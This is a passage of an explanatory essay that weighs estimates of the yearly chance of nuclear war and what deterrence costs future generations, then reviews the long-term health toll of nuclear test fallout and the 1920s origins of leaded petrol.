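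Counting past nuclear wars gives almost no information about p, because there has been only one, and only one side had the bomb. Some analysts count near misses instead. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Multiplying the yearly rate of such incidents by the chance that each one leads to war gives an estimate of p. If a serious incident came every ten years and one in twenty led to war, p would be 0.5%. Past incidents offer some guidance on the rate, but the chance that one leads to war is largely a guess. Rendall cites a 2013 model of accidental war between the United States and Russia, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, to support the cautious conclusion that the yearly chance is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million.

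Other researchers ask people for their estimates. The largest survey of this kind, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), covered 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The typical participant spent nine hours on the work. Participants estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045.

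Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. One was a 2022 tournament, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, in which 169 forecasters made forecasts about various catastrophes. The table below gives median answers. The yearly rates for 2024 assume a period of 21 years, and the last column applies the formula above to each rate.

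| Who answered | Event | Chance | Per year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% | 50% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% | 89% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Loss of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Loss of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% | 5% |
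| 110 experts, 2024 | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.24% | 22% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Sample of the US public, 2024 | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 10% | 0.5% | 39% |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the surveys asking about different events. A single bomb on a battlefield would count in the 1997 survey, while the 2022 question required about 800 million deaths. But the three groups in 2024 answered the same question, and their medians still differ by a factor of ten.

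It is hard to say which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record on questions that take decades. Old forecasts don't help much. The experts of 2005 gave a 20% chance of an attack within ten years. No attack came, but if their estimate was right, there was still an 80% chance of that result. In addition, most participants in the 2024 survey lived in the United States, Western Europe or South Asia, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

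The survey may be more useful for what it shows about changes in p. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk. Experts also thought that six policies together would halve the risk. Halving the experts' rate would cut the risk over a century from 22% to about 11%. Their favourite policies were a secure communications network between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and official reviews of how a weapon might be used by accident, but they gave each only a 15% chance of adoption. Participants thought some better-known proposals, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, mattered less, according to Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*.

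The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has long argued that analysts are overconfident about nuclear crises, and Rendall draws on his work to explain why. People tend to attribute an outcome to either skill or luck. Airline passengers who land safely credit the pilot and the engineers, although good luck also played a small part, and an airline that flies for long enough will eventually have a crash. Similarly, a crisis that ended well partly by luck can later look like proof that leaders know how to manage crises. Relying on deterrence for ever would also require foreseeing every way it could fail.

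Walker gives a different reason to be careful with expert opinion. He writes that in nuclear-armed states, the belief that deterrence is manageable can become dogma, and people who challenge it risk losing any role in nuclear policy. If so, a survey of experts may leave out some people who would have given higher estimates.

Both criticisms suggest that low estimates are too low, but neither provides a better estimate. For a war that kills many millions, an annual probability anywhere from about 0.05% to 1% seems defensible. Over a century, that means a chance of between about 5% and 63%.

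### What a war would do to the climate

A nuclear war would kill people immediately through blast, burns and radiation, and it might kill many more through hunger. Explosions over cities would start fires. If enough of these merged into firestorms, the rising heat could carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that washes out lower smoke within weeks, and the soot could stay there for years. It would absorb sunlight and cool the ground, and harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war. The scientists who first modelled this in the early 1980s called it nuclear winter.

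*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that larger studies in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing summers but supported the general conclusion. Interest then faded until 2007, when university scientists began to model smaller wars. One study found that a war between India and Pakistan would significantly reduce rice growing in China for a decade. Another found that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the planet as much as the coldest part of the last ice age, even with today's smaller arsenals. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us* (Abbasi, 2025) cites an estimate that smoke from cities burned by just 2% of the world's weapons could leave more than two billion people starving.

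Scientists at American weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are much more doubtful. Nearly everyone agrees that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but researchers disagree about how much would get there. That depends on how much there is to burn in a modern city, how well rubble burns, and how much soot the rain removes on the way up. The cities that burned in the Second World War are a poor guide because building materials and fire safety have changed since then.

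Ross thinks institutional interests explain much of this division. The laboratories benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, and severe cooling would undermine the case for a first strike, since the attacker's own population might starve even if the enemy never fired back. But many university scientists also see their results as an argument against current nuclear policy. These motives are a good reason to want independent checks, but they are not evidence of how high soot rises.

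The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling and left out radioactive fallout. It criticised earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than countries now have, or for assuming that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. For future research, it proposed studying four hypothetical wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did not estimate how bad any of them would be, because each step from the explosions to the famine adds uncertainty. The largest gaps concern the fires and how people would respond. The review summarises the evidence fairly, but it should not reassure anyone, because the uncertainty includes very bad outcomes.

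A panel of 21 scientists is preparing an assessment of the effects of nuclear war for the UN General Assembly, due in 2027. The United Nations last published a comparable study in 1988. Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. China voted in favour and the United States abstained.

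The smoke from a nuclear war would clear within years, and the oceans might take decades to recover from the cooling. The war would probably harm people centuries later only if it also caused something more lasting, such as the loss of many species, human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) cites researchers who think that survivors of such a catastrophe would be unlikely to rebuild an advanced civilisation. There is very little evidence on this, because no industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide.

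### Who benefits and who pays

Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, accepted for the sake of argument that nuclear weapons make war less likely. He objected that deterrence benefits people now alive, by giving them "a better chance of dying in bed", while everyone born after the eventual war has to live with the damage. He later borrowed a term from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who calls fossil fuels a "front-loaded" good because people enjoy them now and later generations suffer most of the harm. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* makes the same argument. Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might divide benefits and harms between generations in a similar way.

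Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, great powers would fight two wars a century and each would kill 50 million people. That is an average of 1 million deaths a year. Now suppose that with nuclear weapons, the chance of a major war is only 0.1% a year, but such a war would kill 800 million people alive at the time. The average is 800,000 deaths a year, so people now alive are slightly better off with the weapons.

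Now suppose that the war would also do as much harm to people born later as another 3 billion deaths. This adds the equivalent of 3 million deaths a year to the expected harm, making the total nearly four times the harm expected without nuclear weapons. If p stays the same, each later generation faces the same calculation. Each can reasonably decide to keep the weapons, and this can continue until the war happens.

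The conflict between generations depends heavily on p. With these numbers, a yearly chance above 0.125% would make the weapons harmful on balance even to people now alive, who would then have a selfish reason to get rid of them. Below about 0.026%, the weapons would benefit everyone on balance, including future people. Several of the survey estimates fall between these two thresholds or close to them, but different assumptions about the number of deaths would shift both thresholds substantially.

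Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that most of the damage from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties, who had no say in it. These include people in neutral countries and animals, but he expects future people to be the largest group. His claim depends on the war causing a severe nuclear winter or a lasting collapse. If the weapons laboratories' soot estimates are right, a much larger share of the victims would be citizens of the countries that fought.

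### Why voters give the danger low priority

In two online polls in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime at close to 50%. If they were knowingly passing the risk to their descendants, we would expect them to think they were fairly safe themselves. In polls from 2015 to 2018, between 75% and 80% of Russians said that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would lead to human extinction. Yet in mid-2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, Americans still named inflation as their country's most serious problem.

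A study of students at the University of New Hampshire in the 1980s found the same pattern. Rendall reports that 44% of them thought the chance of nuclear war before 2000 was at least one in two, and 88% did not expect, or did not want, to survive it. More than half were involved in some social or political cause, but only 12% did anything about the nuclear arms race.

Part of the explanation is timing. When researchers in 1986 asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the most important danger facing the country, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. Helplessness also seems to matter. Britons in 1987 thought their country had not caused the danger and could do nothing about it. Americans and Russians have tended to like the idea of every country disarming together, but they doubt it will happen,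 and each blames other countries. Fear doesn't necessarily create support for disarmament, since Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack are more likely to want to keep the weapons.

These polls may exaggerate how much people worry. In one European survey that Rendall mentions, 80% of people agreed at least partly that the prospect of nuclear war frightened them, but 39% also agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about it. Asking the question may produce some of the fear. Still, the evidence suggests people are putting off a hard problem more than they are deliberately exploiting their descendants. Politicians also get little credit for acting, because nobody can prove a policy prevented a war.

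Stärk (2025), in *False Twins*, thinks this injustice is harder to recognise than that of climate change, partly because nobody can predict when the harm will occur. Climate change causes floods and heatwaves that people can react to, whereas the first clear evidence that the nuclear risk was too high may be a nuclear war.

Concern seems to be rising among people who study global dangers. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (allAfrica) reports that large-scale war rose 16 places in two years to become the top fear in a UN survey of 1,300 people from government, business, academia and other organisations. Respondents were asked about war in general, not nuclear war specifically. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that a commission of 37 experts for *The Lancet* put nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI at the top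 of a list of 17 threats to health this century.

### The case for deterrence

Supporters of deterrence can point out that great powers fought each other about twice a century in the modern era but have not done so since 1945. The last two such wars killed tens of millions of people. If fear of nuclear weapons has prevented even one more, it has saved an enormous number of people and benefited their descendants.

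If great-power wars still came at random at a rate of two per century, there would be about a one in five chance of having none in 81 years. So the long peace could be luck, but more likely something changed. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible explanation, although trade, alliances and the spread of democracy may also have helped.

Kenneth Waltz and the historian Lawrence Freedman also took the absence of nuclear war as evidence that deterrence is reliable. That inference is weaker. Someone in 1945 might have thought p was equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 44% if p is 1% and 92% if p is 0.1%. After 81 such years, this person should lower the probability that p is 1% from one half to about one third, which is a real change but still leaves plenty of reason to worry.

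Some of the credit may belong to the nuclear taboo, a term made well known by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald for the strong feeling that using these weapons would be wrong in almost any circumstances. The taboo helps to explain, as deterrence can't, why the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none. Walker writes that nuclear-armed states have absorbed this aversion, or at least a tradition of non-use, even though their governments routinely deny it.

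Nobody knows whether the taboo would survive a great-power war. Lewis-Jones doubts it, and cites a series of 15 war games about a conflict over Taiwan, 3 of which ended in an all-out nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The games show that people who start with a limited war can end up in an all-out nuclear one, but 3 in 15 is not an estimate of the real probability, because players don't have to live with the consequences.

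The best argument for keeping the weapons is probably that disarmament is also dangerous. If large conventional wars became more common in a disarmed world, and the countries fighting them could rebuild their bombs, disarmament might increase the chance of nuclear war. A fair comparison is between p with the weapons and p without them, and the second is even harder to estimate. Rendall concedes much to this argument. He thinks disarmament would be feasible under an international government with the power to enforce it, which no one expects soon.

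Nye also argued that deterrence could be justified because it protected other values, such as freedom from tyranny. Rendall replies that Soviet rule over the United States might have lasted a few decades, while the effects of a nuclear war could have been permanent. Rendall seems right if we add up the harm over all of history. But the people making the decision would have had to accept a great sacrifice, since they were the ones who would have lived under that rule.

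Countries have options between disarming and keeping their arsenals as they are. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, has proposed "winter-safe" deterrence, with arsenals too small to cause a nuclear winter or weapons that start fewer fires. If this worked, countries would still deter each other, but a war would do far less harm to neutral countries and later generations. One danger is that leaders might be more willing to use weapons they thought were less destructive.

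### Disagreements about facts and about future people

Most of these disputes are about facts, such as the size of p, how many conventional wars deterrence prevents, how high soot would rise, whether civilisation would recover, and how safe a disarmed world would be. Research could narrow some of them. The soot question is the most promising, because scientists can study large fires and compare their models.

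How much weight to give people not yet born is a moral question. In the invented example above, with a 0.1% chance of war each year, someone who counts only people now alive should keep the weapons, while someone who counts everyone equally should give them up, even if the two agree on every fact. People also disagree about whether preventing all later lives would make extinction worse than the deaths it involves.

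Whether someone favours disarmament or deterrence doesn't depend only on how much they care about the future. If p were 1% in the same example, even a purely selfish generation would want to disarm, because its own expected losses would be eight times as large with the weapons as without them. And someone who cares deeply about future people might want to keep the weapons for now, if they think the attempt to disarm would be the most dangerous period of all.

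## Nuclear testing: fallout that outlasts the tests

Countries have carried out about 2,069 nuclear tests since 1945, according to Casey-Maslen and Østern's *Is it Safe?* (2025), a study for the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid. About a quarter were atmospheric tests, including those in space and under water, and China carried out the last of these in 1980. Unlike nuclear arsenals, fallout persists without governments maintaining it, and some of the material from the atmospheric tests will stay radioactive for thousands of years.

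### From nitrogen to carbon-14

A nuclear explosion produces many radioactive isotopes, which are unstable forms of ordinary elements. Each isotope decays at its own fixed rate, and its half-life is the time half of its atoms take to decay.

Iodine-131 from the American tests in Nevada settled on pasture far from the test site. Brown and Spire describe how cows ate the grass and concentrated the iodine in their milk, and how people who drank the milk stored it in their thyroid glands. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so almost none is left three months after a test, but a cancer that it starts may take years to appear.

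Strontium-90 and caesium-137 have half-lives of about 30 years. Strontium collects in bones and teeth, while caesium on the ground also irradiates people from outside the body. A little under a quarter of the amount of these isotopes that the large tests of 1962 released has not yet decayed.

These three isotopes are fragments of split uranium or plutonium. Carbon-14 comes from the air around the bomb. The explosion releases a huge number of neutrons, and when the nucleus of a nitrogen atom captures one, it ejects a proton and becomes carbon-14:

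n + ¹⁴N → p + ¹⁴C

The new carbon-14 forms carbon dioxide, which plants absorb. Animals eat the plants, and the sea dissolves some of the remaining gas. Carbon-14 behaves almost exactly like ordinary carbon, which makes up about 18% of a person's weight, so living things cannot keep it out. When a carbon-14 atom decays inside the body, it turns back into nitrogen and emits an electron that can damage DNA.

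Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, or 190 generations of 30 years each, so more than 99% of the carbon-14 from the tests still exists. It has spread through the air, the oceans and every living thing, and nobody can remove it the way workers dig up soil that contains lead.

In the 1950s the American physicist Edward Teller helped turn President Eisenhower against a test ban by promising "clean" hydrogen bombs that would produce almost no fallout. As von Hippel (2022) recounts in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, the Soviet scientist O. I. Leipunskii pointed out that these bombs would still release neutrons and make carbon-14.

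### Sakharov's estimate

Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, took up Leipunskii's point. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated how many people each megaton of testing would eventually harm. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.)

Sakharov's main difficulty was working out how much bomb carbon would end up in people. He solved it by looking at natural carbon-14, which cosmic rays make by the same reaction and have made for so long that its level is steady. He knew roughly how many atoms form each second and how many decay each second in a gram of carbon. Dividing the second number by the first gave the number of decays per gram that each new atom would eventually cause, so he did not need to trace its path through the air and sea.

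The rest was multiplication:

1. A one-megaton explosion releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, whether its energy comes from fission or fusion.
2. Each carbon-14 atom eventually causes about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ decays per gram of carbon, so a megaton causes about 4.5 million decays per gram.
3. Someone who lived through the whole decay would receive about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgens, an old unit equal to roughly a hundredth of a sievert.
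4. The world's population over the next few thousand years would be 30 billion.
5. Each roentgen would seriously harm 3 people in 10,000, through hereditary disease, cancer and other effects.

Multiplying the last three numbers gives about 6,750 victims of carbon-14 per megaton. Sakharov rounded intermediate results and reported 6,600, spread over about 8,000 years. Strontium and caesium raised the total to about 10,000 per megaton, and the extra victims would be people then alive and their children. He assumed that countries had tested 50 megatons so far, which meant 330,000 victims from carbon-14 and 500,000 in all. Countries had actually tested about 95 megatons by the end of 1957.

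### Von Hippel's reworking

Atmospheric tests eventually totaled 440 megatons. Scaling Sakharov's carbon-14 estimate to that total gives about 3 million victims. Von Hippel compared this with a calculation from newer figures. Assuming a future population of 10 billion, a United Nations scientific committee had estimated the total dose from the tests' carbon-14, summed across everyone exposed, at 26 million person-sieverts. The US National Academies had estimated in 2006 that each sievert causes cancer in 5–20% of the people who receive it. Multiplying the total dose by this risk gives 1.3 to 5.2 million cancer cases, about half of them fatal with the treatment of the time.

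The UN committee also estimated that 90% of the carbon-14 dose will come after 2050. On these figures, between 1.2 and 4.7 million of the cases will result from radiation received after then, nearly all in people not yet born.

The close match with Sakharov is partly luck, because two errors in his estimate nearly cancelled. In a check included in a 1990 reprint of Sakharov's paper, von Hippel found that the population dose was about four times too high and the risk per unit of dose about six times too low.

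Sakharov also expected much of the harm to be hereditary. The 2006 review found no demonstrable genetic harm in the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, though it still assumed some risk. The carbon will irradiate each new generation directly, so the forecast for later generations does not depend on inherited damage.

Any forecast over thousands of years is uncertain, because medicine may make most cancers curable and nobody knows how many people will be alive. Burning fossil fuels also adds carbon that contains no carbon-14 to the atmosphere, which dilutes the carbon-14 already there. According to von Hippel, this has already lowered the concentration of natural carbon-14 by about ten times as much as testing raised it.

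### The dispute over very small doses

If the UN committee's figures are right, somebody born in 2100 will receive about 0.02 millisieverts from the tests' carbon-14 over a lifetime, about as much as natural radiation delivers in three days. At the National Academies' risk rates, the chance that this dose causes a cancer is between one and four in a million. The total dose is large only because so many people will be exposed.

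No study could detect such a small effect, so the estimates rely on data from people who received much larger doses, above all the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers then apply the linear no-threshold hypothesis, which assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, down to zero.

Sakharov argued that reducing the radiation dose reduces the number of harmful genetic alterations but never to zero, because a single act of ionisation can alter a gene. Tilman Ruff, who contributed to the Norwegian People's Aid study, takes the same view in AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026). Radioactive carbon from nuclear tests adds to the natural radiation people receive throughout their lives.

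Critics of the linear hypothesis point out that cells repair damaged DNA, and may repair nearly all of it when the damage is slight. The risk at very low doses could then be far lower than the hypothesis predicts, or zero. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, uses the hypothesis to set safety limits but advises against multiplying trivial doses by huge populations to predict deaths.

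Most of the worldwide harm from testing is still to come if the linear hypothesis is right, but if the critics are right, most of it came from shorter-lived isotopes and is largely over. The linear hypothesis is a reasonable default, but the evidence for it is much weaker at 0.02 millisieverts than at the doses researchers have studied. Even someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance of being right, and assumed there was otherwise no harm, should still expect between 650,000 and 2.6 million cases.

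An older version of this dispute concerned carbon-14 from the bombs. EARTH Magazine's *Nuclear Fallout* reports that the chemist Willard Libby, who supported testing, dismissed it as insignificant beside the natural amount. The tests raised the natural level by only about 2%. Sakharov answered that two world wars had added less than 10% to the twentieth century's death rate, and nobody thought that made war acceptable.

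### Why the death tolls differ

Published death tolls from testing range from thousands to millions, largely because they cover different people, periods and isotopes.

| Source | What it covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| CDC and NCI | Fallout over the United States from all countries' tests | About 11,000 |
| University of Arizona, 2017 | Nevada tests, mostly American deaths | 340,000–460,000 |
| Von Hippel | Cancers worldwide from carbon-14, over thousands of years | 0.65–2.6 million, if half the cases are fatal |
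| Norwegian People's Aid | Cancer and heart disease worldwide from atmospheric tests, over time | About 4 million |

The lowest figure comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Cancer Institute (NCI), which estimated the doses Americans had received and multiplied them by the risk. The National Research Council's *Exposure of the American Population to Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2003) found that the agencies had used the best available data. Its summary attributes most of the deaths to thyroid cancer from iodine-131, which is puzzling because most people survive thyroid cancer.

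Norwegian People's Aid estimates at least 2 million cancer deaths from nuclear testing and a similar number from heart attacks and strokes. The heart attack and stroke estimate is less certain because the evidence linking low radiation doses to heart disease is weaker. Casey-Maslen and Østern estimate that about a quarter of the cancer deaths, or 500,000, have already occurred. Americans were about 6% of the world's population in 1960, so their proportional share would be 30,000. That is within a factor of three of the CDC-NCI figure, so the two estimates conflict much less than they seem to.

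The 2017 study is harder to reconcile with the others. In it, the economist Keith Meyers compared death rates in American counties that had received different amounts of fallout, rather than starting from doses. This method can detect harm that dose estimates miss, but some other difference between the counties could produce what looks like an effect of fallout.

A rough check suggests caution about Meyers's estimate. The UN committee put the worldwide dose from fission products, the fragments of split atoms, at 4 million person-sieverts for all atmospheric tests. At the National Academies' risk rates, that dose would cause between 100,000 and 400,000 cancer deaths worldwide. Meyers's estimate for the Nevada tests alone is near or above the top of that range. Either the standard estimates of dose or risk are much too low, or something besides fallout raised death rates in those counties.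 The second explanation seems more likely, but the study is a good reason to re-examine the doses.

### People near the test sites

People who lived close to the explosions received far larger doses, so the case that testing harmed them doesn't depend on the low-dose dispute. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Radioactive coral dust fell on Rongelap, about 120 kilometres away, where children mistook it for snow.

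Makhijani (2025), in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, reports that thyroid doses averaged 270 milligrays even on the atolls that officials classed as having low exposure, compared with 170 among people evacuated from Pripyat after the Chernobyl accident. US government scientists have estimated at various times that the tests would cause 170 to 500 extra cancers among the Marshallese. Relative to population, that is equivalent to 2 to 6 million cancers in the United States in the 1950s.

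France conducted 193 tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996. Norwegian SciTech News' *Authorities concealed fallout from atomic bombs* reports that the authorities hid the fallout and that new calculations suggest up to 110,000 people may have received doses above the assumed safe level. The Soviet Union conducted 456 tests at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Young children are the most vulnerable to radiation, and infants are about four times as sensitive to its cancer-causing effects as middle-aged adults.

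Compensation is patchy, partly because doctors can rarely prove what caused a particular cancer. A 2010 French law pays people who develop certain cancers if they can show where they were and when, and produce medical records. Of 1,026 successful claims, only 2 came from Algeria, where France also tested. Since 1990, the United States has paid some people who lived downwind of its tests, and in 2025 Congress extended the scheme to all of New Mexico. Marshall Islanders with cancer still have to travel to Hawaii, the Philippines or Taiwan for treatment.

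Secrecy makes claims harder to prove. Algeria doesn't know exactly where France buried radioactive waste, and British and American studies of the tests' effects in Kiribati remain classified. No nuclear-armed state has formally apologised for its tests, and no international body has the job of helping affected countries. The UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, in force since 2021, requires its members to help victims and clean up contaminated land, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

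### The 1963 test ban

Atmospheric testing peaked shortly before most of it stopped. In 1961 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out 176 tests with a combined yield of 264 megatons. When Sakharov told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that some of the tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

Protests against fallout had spread around the world, helped by the discovery of strontium-90 in children's milk teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments. They were already negotiating a ban on all tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer.

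Sakharov urged Soviet leaders to leave underground tests out of the test ban treaty, and this time they took his advice. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 committed the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground.

Banning atmospheric tests was much easier than disarmament. An atmospheric test spreads radioactive material across borders, where other countries can detect it without sending inspectors. A government that cheated would probably be found out and would gain little, since it could test legally underground. The three countries also gave up little military strength under the treaty. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, points out that each kept its weapons and went on developing new ones. Fallout also reached these countries' own citizens, so the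 people demanding change included voters whose children drank contaminated milk.

The ban came late, after the three countries had released 409 of the eventual 440 megatons. France and China did not join the treaty and added the other 31 before they stopped atmospheric testing, France in 1974 and China in 1980. Still, by von Hippel's figures, each extra year of testing at the average rate of 1961 and 1962 would have caused between 400,000 and 1.6 million more cases. Underground tests release much less into the air, though they can leak gas and contaminate groundwater.

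In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. It can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023 (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, The Korea Times, 2026). Even so, fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 confirmed tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades. North Korea conducted the most recent one in 2017.

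### Talk of renewed testing

In late 2025 Donald Trump ordered the US Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that the order was hard to interpret, because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons. Some people thought Trump meant exploding warheads, and others thought he meant testing missiles. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny.

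The US government made a more specific accusation in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, said that China had held explosive nuclear tests and prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. He said China had hidden the tests by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* reports that the head of the organisation that monitors the test ban said its sensors had found no sign of the alleged test in June 2020. This does not rule out a test, because decoupling is meant to hide explosions from such sensors. China called the accusation a pretext for American testing.

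On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada using chemical rather than nuclear explosives. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* reports that the purpose was to improve detection of decoupled nuclear tests.

November's declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin has two sentences on nuclear weapons, and neither mentions testing. That month the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, and repeated that Russia would respond if another country tested first, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia is known to have resumed nuclear explosions.

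If they do, the tests will probably be underground, since the 1963 treaty still binds both countries. Such tests would add little carbon-14 to the air. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, is more worried that they would lead to new kinds of nuclear weapons and a greater risk of miscalculation.

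## Leaded petrol: a century of use and the lead left behind

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol made car engines run better. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in July 2021. Unlike nuclear fallout, lead never decays, so much of the lead from car exhausts is still in the ground.

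### Why GM chose lead

"Knock" is the noise an engine makes when its fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Sutton explains in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* that knock damages engines and makes them less efficient. It also limits engine design, because compressing the fuel and air more gets more power from each gallon but makes knock more likely. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock, and tetraethyl lead raised the octane of cheap petrol.

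GM's researchers had been looking for such an additive since 1916 and had found several. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), lead was not technically the best, but a penny's worth treated a gallon. In 1923 Midgley calculated that it could earn about $36 million a year. GM called the product "Ethyl", a name that left out lead, and in 1924 set up the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell it.

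The main alternative was ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. Kovarik (2003), an earlier paper also titled *ETHYL*, reports that a pint and a half of ethanol in a gallon of petrol prevented knock about as well as three grams of tetraethyl lead. About two dozen other industrial countries already used ethanol as motor fuel. Pure ethanol made engines hard to start in the cold, and blends could separate if water got into the tank, but chemists knew how to deal with both problems.

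Ethanol lost to lead partly because it cost more. In 1925 the Ford Motor Company reported that ethanol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. A pint and a half would therefore have cost two to four cents, compared with one cent for lead, though the ethanol would also have replaced some of the petrol. Ownership probably mattered more, since the Ethyl Corporation held the patents on leaded petrol, while any distillery could make ethanol.

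GM's researchers expected cars to run on ethanol once oil became scarce, and they saw lead as a way to introduce high-compression engines before then. New oilfields in the late 1920s removed the pressure to switch. In April 1925 Midgley told a meeting of chemists that lead was the only available material that could reduce engine knock, although he had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also did so. The industry has called Kovarik's history distorted, but Midgley's statements support its account of the alternatives to lead.

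### Warnings in the 1920s

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the US Public Health Service asked whether it might seriously endanger the public. Midgley answered that the company had considered the question carefully but had no experimental data. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison".

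The first victims of leaded petrol were the workers who made it. In October 1924, men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent, and five died within a week. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths at three plants, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925, the makers suspended sales.

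Leaded petrol does not fit the Collingridge dilemma neatly. In 1925 it was easy to control because it was off the market, and experts had already predicted the harm, though they could not prove it. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens", as *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts.

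In *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of technology, Nielsen (2026) lists leaded petrol with asbestos, the pesticide DDT and CFCs, which Midgley also helped to develop. Nielsen writes that the inventors intended to help humanity and that the harms were "too easy to contest". The point about the harms describes the 1925 debate well, but the point about intentions seems generous to Midgley and GM, who had received specific warnings before they sold any leaded petrol.

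### The Kehoe rule

On 20 May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom GM had hired a year earlier to investigate its factories, promised that the companies would stop selling it at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". Alan Loeb, who has written about the conference, calls this the Kehoe rule. Another doctor proposed the opposite rule, that leaded petrol should stay off the market until someone showed it was safe.

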